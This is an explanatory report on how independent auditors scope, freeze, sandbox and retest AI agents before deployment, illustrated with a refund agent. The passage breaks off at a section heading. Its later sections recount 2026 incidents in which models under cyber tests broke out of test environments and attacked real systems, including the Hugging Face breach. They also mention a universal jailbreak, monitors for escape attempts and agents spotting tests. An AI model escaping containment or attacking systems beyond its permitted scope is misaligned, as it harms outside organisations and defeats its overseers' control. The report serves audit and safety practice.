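# Independent pre-deployment audits of AI agents: scope, sandboxes, access and independence

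## What a pre-deployment audit of an AI agent involves

In a pre-deployment audit, an evaluator from outside the firm that built an AI agent examines one fixed version of the agent before the public or paying customers start to use it. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, calls software tools and acts over several steps with limited human supervision. The evaluator gives the agent tasks in a closed environment, records what it does, and judges whether the evidence supports the builder's claims or meets a published standard. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models arrange such tests before a release, while vendors, which build and sell agent products, arrange them to satisfy business customers.

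Pre-deployment auditing of AI agents is a young practice, and even its basic terminology varies between authors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts, which they negotiate separately with each developer.

### The agent, the harness and the sandbox

Suppose a retailer wants to buy an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the retailer's order records and customers' emails. It can issue refunds of up to $200 on its own, send email, and escalate cases to staff. A vendor built the agent on a language model licensed from a frontier developer. This example includes most of what an auditor has to deal with.

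The language model in this product only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions. The harness includes the prompts that describe the job, the interfaces to the order database and the payment system, the memory that carries a case from one step to the next, the control logic, and the rules for retrying a failed call.

Both the model and the harness can change from week to week, so the vendor and the auditor record the model, harness, tools, permissions, safeguards and data, and nobody alters them until the audit is over. Keeping them fixed is difficult. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, and providers who switched to a weaker model without telling anyone when their servers were overloaded. Outside evaluators have limited means of noticing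 such changes.

The auditor runs the frozen version in a sandbox, a controlled environment where the agent can act without affecting real systems, money or people. A sandbox for the refund agent might contain invented orders, a mail server with no outside connection, and a payment system that moves no funds. Each run leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The auditor can use the trace to check whether the agent looked up the order before it paid the refund.

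How much else the auditor sees depends on the access the vendor or developer grants. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, such as a customer's email and the refund that followed. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works). The refund agent's vendor cannot grant white-box access, because the developer keeps the weights.

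Authors define these levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes fine-tuning (further training the model on the evaluator's own data) in grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues instead place custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code, documentation and logs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also uses this category, which there covers code, documentation, data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. A reader therefore learns little from the term "grey-box access" unless the auditor lists what it saw.

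### Why testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot

Evaluators used to test a language model by typing a question and judging its answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that this is no longer enough, because when a model uses tools and keeps track of information over many steps, its performance also depends on the environment and the harness. A harness that saves its state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that the same model never completes in a simpler one. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness used compaction, a method of preserving the relevant context as a run grows longer.

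An agent's performance in an audit also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it is allowed to use. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the evaluation did not show the most that the system could do.

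Many such tests examine OpenAI's own models, and a developer has reasons to want evaluators to use particular setups. But government testers had reached a similar view earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, lists "scaffolding", another name for much of the harness, among the ways to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI leaves open how the choice of harness affects tests of whether a model tends to misbehave, as opposed to tests of what it can do.

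State and permissions introduce failures that no single answer would reveal. Suppose a customer who paid $150 writes three times about the same order, and the refund agent pays out $150 each time. Each payment is under the $200 limit, so an auditor who tested one message at a time would never find the $300 overpayment. Customers can also write emails containing text meant to steer the agent, which reads that text as part of its normal work.

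When a chatbot wrongly tells a customer "you qualify for a refund", a member of staff can still refuse to pay, but an agent that makes the same mistake has already sent the money. An auditor of agents must therefore check what changed in the sandbox, and cannot rely on the agent's report of its own work.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a single test or measurement. An auditor might send the refund agent 500 simulated requests and count the wrong payments. That count measures the agent's errors under the test conditions, but it isn't enough to decide whether the retailer should trust the product.

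An audit goes further and reaches a judgement. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. In the refund case, the auditor would compare the count of wrong payments, the harness settings and the vendor's documentation with a stated claim, such as that the agent never pays more than $200 on one order without staff approval. OpenAI calls much the same thing an "assessment", a broader judgement that can rest on test data, document review and interviews. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a frontier developer as a whole, including its information security and safety decisions, whereas a pre-deployment audit of an agent covers one frozen version.

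Certification is a formal statement that follows from such work. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, defines it as a third party's attestation that a product, process or person has been shown to meet specified requirements. It requires a published standard. According to a note in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity such as this does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

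Whether the science can yet support certificates for AI systems is debatable. In its early account, the AI Security Institute judged the field too immature for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Commercial certifiers have since begun certifying agents.

Who performs an assessment is separate from what kind of work it involves. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the first party, generally the supplier, from the second party, generally the purchaser or user, and the third party, an independent entity. A test of the refund agent is a first-party assessment if the vendor runs it, a second-party assessment if the retailer does, and a third-party assessment if an outside laboratory does. Under ANSI's scheme, any of the three may test, but only a third party may certify. A supplier that vouches for its own product issues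 a declaration rather than a certificate.

ANSI considers a testing laboratory independent when it has no interest in the supplier and no user's interest in the product. This is stricter than requiring a separate organisation. A third-party auditor of AI agents may be separate from both the vendor and the retailer and still take its fee from the vendor.

### Frontier models and enterprise products

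Frontier audits test models that their developers have not yet released. A few organisations do most of this work. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend), and Irregular tests skill at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, which began building its evaluation team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines misuse, autonomy and the strength of safeguards. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

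OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model) since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, the outside tests covered long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, planning biology lab work, and offensive cybersecurity. Some evaluators received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's reasoning.

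Auditors usually have a few weeks at most, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. To work within this limit, staff at the AI Security Institute designed their experiments and drafted the structure of their report before they received the model. They ran automated tests first, which took a few days. If the results were worrying, human experts followed up, which could take several weeks.

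In the enterprise setting, an audit starts from a finished product such as the refund agent. The harness belongs to the vendor and is part of what the customer buys, whereas evaluators of frontier models often supply their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs AIUC-1, a standard for agents and the main scheme considered here. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the systems the standard covers as agents that browse the web and write and execute code.

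Several firms share the work, and the descriptions here all come from firms that sell the service. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says that AIUC conducts the technical evaluations and issues the certificates, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the detailed reports. The British certification firm BSI has a similar role, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the vendor's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, which holds a provisional accreditation, says that auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs. LRQA, another partner, names the software firms UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the early adopters.

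The two settings depend on each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying frontier model. An auditor can establish that the refund agent respected its limit in the sandbox, but the developer and its evaluators are better placed to study how the licensed model behaves in unusual conditions.

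### What outsiders contribute

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, divides the work of outside assessors into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun important tests to see whether the results hold, review whether a test measures what the developer claims, or check all the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Each method has limits. Reruns are expensive, and model outputs vary from run to run. A review of methods cannot catch faults that appear only when the test runs. A review of documents covers the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation.

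Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, which the assessor chooses. Some of these tests are open-ended, like METR's tests of autonomy, and others are adversarial, with testers trying to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. When teams using different methods agree, their findings are stronger evidence than a repeat of the developer's test, though the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill.

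Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer's team uses. The Forum acknowledges that this work is less about judging safety claims. A buyer should not count it as an outside check just because an external specialist took part.

OpenAI's collaborations similarly include independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on tasks from their own field. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI chose a review of methods. The central experiment was to train the model toward harmful abilities and see how capable it could become, and few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat that. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for declining others.

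The Forum describes its members' practices and does not cover wider AI auditing or regulatory compliance, so its list reflects what developers want from outsiders. The retailer in the refund case mostly needs someone to check the vendor's figures (confirmation) and someone to try to make the agent pay out when it should not (robustness).

### The steps of an audit

An audit of the refund agent would run roughly in this order, although the steps overlap and the auditor may have to return to an earlier one after an unexpected finding.

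1. The auditor and the vendor fix the scope. They write down the claims or criteria that the auditor will judge, and they freeze the version.
2. The auditor builds the sandbox, with false orders, customers, mail and payments that resemble the real ones closely enough to be informative.
3. The vendor grants access to the agent and to whatever traces, settings and documents the claims require. Some of this may need the developer's consent.
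4. The auditor runs the tests, with honest customers and dishonest ones, and repeats them, because the same email can lead to different actions on different runs. This step includes elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest capability or the worst failure that the agent can show.
5. The auditor checks whether the results are valid. It reads traces to find out whether a task was impossible to solve, whether the agent gained credit through a shortcut, and whether it appeared to recognise that it was in a test.
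6. The auditor reports which claims it tested, on which version, with what access and budget, and what it concluded. Where the vendor wants a certificate, the certifying body then decides whether the evidence meets its standard.

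## Deciding what the audit covers and freezing the agent

The retailer that wants to buy the refund agent will probably ask whether it is safe. The auditor can't test that without specifying who might cause harm, what counts as harm, and how much harm the retailer would accept. The auditor therefore agrees on a narrower claim with the vendor, and preferably with the retailer too, and records exactly which agent the claim is about.

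### Turning a question into a testable claim

A testable claim needs a threat model, a failure definition and a pass threshold. The threat model describes who might make the agent fail and what that person can do. For the refund agent, the most likely attacker is a customer who can write anything in an email but cannot enter the vendor's systems. The threat model should also include honest customers, since a muddled request can lead to a wrong payment.

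The failure definition has to be precise enough that two people reading the same trace would agree on whether the agent failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. It checked whether the agents avoided unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the correct amount, verified the customer's identity, and resisted attempts to get around company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. A language model judged the violations, which adds some error, but the result is a good reason to put payment amounts first.

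The auditor might decide that the refund agent fails if it pays more than $200 in total on one order without staff approval, pays back more than the customer spent, or refunds an order that the written policy excludes. The auditor would add up all payments on an order, so the agent would fail if a customer wrote three times about the same $150 purchase and the agent refunded it in full each time.

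The pass threshold sets how many failures the auditor will tolerate in a given number of runs. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, give the example of a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format its output correctly every time, and produce no security violations. They chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition and list calibration as an open problem. A threshold of zero failures means little unless the number of runs is also stated. An agent that overpays in 1% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent attempts without overpaying.

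The retailer's question could then become the claim that, in 300 attempts by simulated customers who can only send email, version 4.2 of the refund agent never pays more than $200 in total on one order without staff approval. The buyer decides whether that is good enough. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, also uses an unauthorised refund as an example. It leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the institution that deploys the agent, not the assessor.

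### Capability, safeguards and comparison

OpenAI sorts the claims that outside evaluators test into three types, and each type needs a different setup.

A capability claim concerns what a system can do at its best, so the evaluator should use the strongest tools and harness and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have. If results are still improving when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report them as a lower bound.

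Safeguard claims concern whether protections hold against a particular attacker with a particular budget. OpenAI reports that experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried the pattern from one turn to the next. Testing with simpler prompts would have supported only a narrower claim about the safeguards. But an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

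To support a comparison claim, the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for every system. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. Otherwise, a difference in scores might have come from the software.

The claim about the $200 limit is a safeguard claim. A retailer choosing between two vendors' agents would want a comparison, but putting both models into the same harness would test a product that neither vendor sells. The auditor can test each agent in its own harness, as long as they label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

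None of OpenAI's types fits a claim about how often the agent gets ordinary refunds wrong very well. A capability test is meant to find the agent's best performance, while the retailer needs to know how it performs on a normal day. The two can differ considerably. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. An auditor should state a reliability claim separately.

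Misalignment claims concern what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI leaves open how to handle different harnesses for these claims, on the grounds that a harness which supports longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear. Capability claims have a simple rule for this, because one genuine success shows that the system can do the task, but there is no such rule for tendencies. If an agent breaks policy with one memory design and behaves well with another, neither result is obviously the true one. Until the method is settled, an auditor can report how often a behaviour appeared in one configuration, but shouldn't generalise from that to the model's overall tendencies.

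### What the auditor freezes

There are two reasons to freeze the agent. First, if the vendor rewrites the prompt halfway through 300 attempts and the agent then overpays twice, the auditor cannot tell whether the new prompt was responsible. Second, another evaluator can only check a result by running the same agent again.

The model's name is not enough to identify the agent. OpenAI uses the word "configuration" for the exact system and conditions under test, and AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a deployed agent has proper controls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how changes to the product around the model made the company's coding agent worse in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Internal tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence, but users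 complained, and Anthropic restored the higher setting a month later. Another change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour, but a bug deleted it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The auditor records the configuration in a manifest, a file that lists every component with a version identifier. If a component is a file, the manifest also lists its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Anyone with the same file can recompute the hash, and even a one-character change to the file produces a different one. The table shows a manifest for the refund agent, with invented values.

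| Component | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Dated snapshot of June 15, 2026, through the developer's own interface; no automatic switch to another model |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature 0.2; medium reasoning effort; at most 40 steps per case |
| System prompt | Full text, hash 9f3c… |
| Tool definitions | Order lookup 2.1, refund 3.0, email 1.4, escalation 1.2; one hash for each description |
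| Credentials and permissions | Test account that can read orders, send email and refund up to $200 per order |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each case; keeps the full history until the case closes |
| Retrieval data | Refund policy and 14 help pages, hash 41ab… |
| Safeguards | Refund limit check 1.8; filter for suspicious emails 0.9 |
| Harness code | Build 4.2.0, hash c07e…; two retries after a failed tool call |

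The entry for credentials lists what the test account may do but omits the password, because other people will read the manifest. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but they cannot prove that the vendor ran those files during the tests.

### What nobody can fully freeze

The refund agent's vendor rents its model from a developer, which can change how the model runs without changing its name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case. From August 5, 2025, the company mistakenly sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic's own evaluations missed it. After one request went to the wrong server, the customer's next request was likely to go there too, so one auditor might have seen many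 bad answers and another none. The rate also depended on how requests reached the model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, which is why the manifest above records the route.

A dated snapshot offers some protection, since an undated name such as "gpt-4o" can come to refer to a newer model, but it may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that measured the coupling between an agent that adapts itself and GPT-4o, which evaluated it. The coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, eight runs with the same protocol and the same dated snapshot all gave exactly zero. The researchers concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently, but they could not see OpenAI's servers, and a fault in the measurement could also produce eight scores of exactly zero. They treat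 the result as one documented case.

Developers also withdraw models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on May 8, 2026 that it would retire two chat models, and it lists August 10 as their shutdown date. OpenAI intends such notice periods for testing how applications behave with replacement models. After the shutdown, nobody outside the company may be able to repeat an audit of an agent built on the old model. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids this problem because it can keep and hash the weights.

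Live web pages and tools on other firms' servers can also change during an audit. The auditor can save copies and use those in the sandbox, but will then learn nothing about later versions. Harmless changes may matter less than expected. When Rabanser and colleagues changed field names, date formats and the layout of tool results, most models handled the changes well, though the study covered only some of the changes that happen in practice and no attacks.

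An agent's output can vary between runs even when every file is identical. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, because small differences in arithmetic and in how a server groups requests can make two runs diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations. Within a single configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent at temperature zero solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. The auditor therefore needs to run even a frozen agent repeatedly to find out how much its behaviour varies.

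### The refund agent's scope statement

With the claim and the manifest settled, the auditor can write the scope statement:

> This audit covers build 4.2.0 of the refund agent, configured as the attached manifest describes, when it handles English-language emails about refunds. It tests whether the agent pays more than $200 in total on one order without staff approval, pays back more than the customer spent, or refunds an order that the policy excludes. Some simulated customers are honest and others are dishonest, and all of them can only send email. The agent passes if it commits none of these failures in 300 attempts by dishonest customers and at most two in 1,000 ordinary requests. The audit excludes attackers who control the systems or staff accounts of the vendor, the developer or the retailer. It also excludes emails in other languages, leaks of customers' personal data, the retailer's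 real payment system, and the model's tendencies outside this harness. Its conclusions do not cover changes the developer makes to the hosted model after the test dates.

The retailer might well object to leaving personal data out of the audit. The agent reads order records and could send one customer's address to another, so the exclusion leaves a serious risk untested. A vendor has an interest in excluding whatever its agent does badly, so a buyer should read the exclusions before the results.

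### Retesting after a change

An audit of a frozen build can quickly go out of date because agent products change every week. By the time the retailer reads about build 4.2.0, the vendor may be selling build 4.5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings state their assumptions explicitly and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Major changes would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would cover smaller ones.

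AIUC makes a similar proposal based on material changes, meaning those that could reasonably alter the risk, weaken a control, take the agent outside its approved limits, or undermine an earlier conclusion. It generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if someone can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. AIUC acknowledges having a commercial interest in third-party assurance. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about new model versions. It would suspend the agent until it passes validation again, with no waivers for agents in the top two risk tiers. That removes the temptation to approve an update without checking it properly, but the retailer would have no refund agent in the meantime.

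Retesting after changes answers the objection well only if somebody reliably notices the changes and classifies them honestly. Under AIUC-1, the vendor documents which changes need formal approval and tests them internally before deployment. Outside testers return at least every three months, so the buyer depends on the vendor's judgement between those rounds of testing.

The practical tool for retesting is a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that the tester runs again after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite of core tasks and past failures, which would run automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or main documents change. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of cases and a simple measure of drift between two consecutive versions:

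$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as paying, refusing or escalating. If 20 of 500 requests end differently after an update, $D$ is 4%, and the auditor reads those 20 cases. Some will differ by chance, so it helps to run the old version twice first and compare the results. *RADE* acknowledges that $D$ misses changes within an outcome type. If the new version refunds $150 where the old one refunded $15, both outcomes count as "pay" and $D$ stays the same, so the auditor has to check the amounts separately.

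Suppose that the vendor makes four changes after the audit of build 4.2.0.

After a model update, the auditor should repeat every test in which the model makes a decision, which means nearly all of them. The auditor can skip tests that bypass the model, such as sending a $201 request directly to the refund tool. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign works everywhere for predicting which cases an update will break, so the auditor can't safely test only those cases. On one coding benchmark, a shift in the model's probabilities predicted these failures fairly well for one update of the Qwen models and less well for the next. The auditor can't rely on a better overall score either, because an update may affect some tasks more than others. In a small trial run by hand, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 coding prompts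 to seven Claude models and found that database and login code stayed stable while tasks with structured output drifted. They also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test on one day and fail one the next, which they took as a hint of a silent change, though random output could explain it equally well.

Suppose the vendor adds a tool that lets the agent issue store credit. The auditor tests the new tool's permissions and limits, then tests it in combination with the existing tools, because a customer might obtain both a refund and a credit for the same order. If the new tool returns text that an outsider can write, the auditor must also repeat the tests for hidden instructions. The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so adding one may change which tool it chooses, and the auditor must rerun the regression suite for ordinary requests. The direct checks on the refund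 tool remain valid if its hash is unchanged.

**Raising the refund limit from $200 to $2,000** may change only one number, but it takes the agent outside the limits that the retailer approved. AIUC would have the buyer reconsider the decision to deploy before the agent uses its wider authority. The auditor repeats the tests around the limit, at $1,999 and $2,001 and with several smaller payments on one order. It also repeats the attacks with more effort, since a dishonest customer can now gain ten times as much. The old pass threshold may be too loose, because ten wrongful payments a month could cost the retailer at most $2,000 before the change and $20,000 after it. The prompt has also changed if it mentions the limit.

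**A reworded prompt.** Anthropic's experience suggests that vendors shouldn't skip the tests after rewording a prompt, even though this looks like the smallest of the changes. On April 16, 2026, the company added a line to its coding agent's system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Engineers later removed lines one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found that the line had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic withdrew the line and now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that system prompt. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were much more sensitive than others to rewordings that kept the meaning of an instruction. The auditor should therefore rerun the whole regression suite and the email attacks, with enough repeats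 to separate a drop of a few points from noise, but doesn't need to recheck the tools and permissions.

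## Building the sandbox and keeping it closed

The auditor will use a sandbox to run all 1,300 cases in the refund agent's scope statement (300 dishonest and 1,000 ordinary). Keeping a sandbox closed is difficult. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents under test reached the real systems of outside organisations, and the developers and evaluators have since published detailed accounts.

### The parts of a sandbox

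The agent's actions run on isolated computers, usually virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, so damage inside it should not spread to the auditor's other work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Under these practices, the sandbox can by default connect only to the model's API, the interface through which software sends text to the model and receives its replies. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot read them.

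The sandbox contains tools like the ones the agent will use at work, along with invented customers, accounts and records. The agent's credentials work only inside the sandbox, and the auditor can revoke them at any time. Evaluators must also protect their own credentials. METR (2026) reports that attackers systematically probed its public systems in early May 2026, possibly seeking access to frontier models. After a separate incident, METR clarified its rules on putting credentials on other people's infrastructure and added spending alerts to its keys where it could.

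A monitor compares the agent's actions and network traffic with what the test permits, and stop conditions define when a run must end. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

After each case, the auditor restores the machines, the records and the agent's memory to a saved starting state, so one case cannot affect the next. The reset has to cover shared services too, because in two of the 2026 incidents, agents found messages that earlier agents had left outside their own machines.

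### Mock tools, staging copies and limited live environments

A mock tool accepts the same commands as the real one and returns a plausible answer, but has no real system behind it. A staging copy is a second installation of the real software, filled with invented data. Many firms already keep one to test changes. A limited live environment is the real system with tight caps, such as refunds of at most $5 to bank cards held by the auditor's staff. It isn't strictly a sandbox, because it moves real money.

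| | Realism | Containment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock tools | Lowest; the tools have only the faults that the auditor thought to include | Strongest; the tools lead nowhere | Low for simple tools; thousands of runs are cheap |
| Staging copy | High; the software has its real rules and errors | Good, if nobody has left a connection to a real system | Moderate; the vendor or retailer must help |
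| Limited live environment | Highest | Weakest; only the caps and the supervision limit the harm | High for each run; staff must watch and reverse transactions |

Realism matters for the payment tool because a real payment service sometimes makes a payment and then fails to confirm it. The refund agent's harness retries twice after a failed tool call, so it could pay a $150 refund three times. An auditor using a mock tool that always confirms would miss this. The auditor can program the mock to lose some confirmations, but a staging copy may also have faults the auditor hadn't thought of. However, a staging copy may still contain a working payment key or the real mail server's address.

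Anthropic took mocking further when it studied a model it had deliberately trained to cheat, using another language model to simulate the result of every tool call. The model under test tried to attack other systems, but its attempts affected no real ones. This method would suit a refund audit less well, because the simulating model might not keep an order's balance consistent.

For the refund agent, the auditor could run all 1,300 cases with mock tools and repeat perhaps 100 on a staging copy to see whether the results differ. A live trial is the retailer's decision and should wait until the agent has passed the other tests.

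### Building the refund agent's sandbox

The auditor installs build 4.2.0 on a virtual machine. If the vendor offers the agent only as a hosted service, the vendor must set up a separate copy on its own servers, and the auditor tests that copy's isolation rather than relying on the vendor's assurance.

The sandbox has one outbound connection, to the dated model snapshot. It passes through a relay that the auditor controls, which adds the API key to each request. Some developers' interfaces can search the web from the developer's servers, so the relay should reject requests that turn this feature on.

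The order database holds invented customers and purchases, including orders of $199 and $201, orders that the refund policy excludes, and orders on which staff have approved a larger payment. The mail server accepts messages to any address but delivers none outside the sandbox. The customers' email addresses end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so they cannot match a public website. Agents may behave differently when they recognise a simulation, so if these addresses look too artificial, the auditor can register a realistic domain instead.

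The mock payment tool writes every refund to a ledger and fails to confirm one payment in fifty. A script plays the retailer's staff, approving some escalated cases, refusing others and sometimes not replying. Three emails about the same order belong to one case, so the auditor resets the sandbox only when the case closes. Resetting it after each email would erase the earlier payments and hide the overpayment the auditor is looking for.

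Any attempt to reach an address outside the sandbox stops the run, and the auditor finds the cause before starting the next case. The run continues after a wrong refund, because the auditor is there to count such errors.

### An open network at Irregular

The incidents of 2026 all involved cybersecurity tests in which developers or evaluators had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

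Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that the company began on July 23. The review found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All three involved test environments from Irregular, the outside evaluator. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two firms.

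In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched the name of the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. No model had to break out of a closed environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

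The total later rose to four. While gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found runs with internet access that it had missed in its first search, including an incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, partly because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have occurred in a properly isolated environment.

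Other developers had also used Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told it on July 29 about a model that had exploited a real website, again because the site's name matched that of a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. A spokesperson for Irregular told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the three developers' cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". If so, the cases share one faulty environment and should not be counted as independent failures.

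Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts don't fully agree. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The scenarios may have shared a network setting, but neither firm says so. Irregular says that it normally checks fictional names against real ones, but that its review missed a little-known domain. It also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", since it gives no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for checking them.

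### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, began in a test environment that OpenAI ran without an outside evaluator and described in its first statement as "highly isolated". The AI agents being tested had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an OpenAI-hosted service that did. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their test.

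OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

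OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were connected to the breach, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The staff who received the June alert let the test continue, which suggests that better detection would not have been enough.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is a retrospective claim about its own system, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the investigation helped the company get better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

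### The AI Security Institute's open internet access

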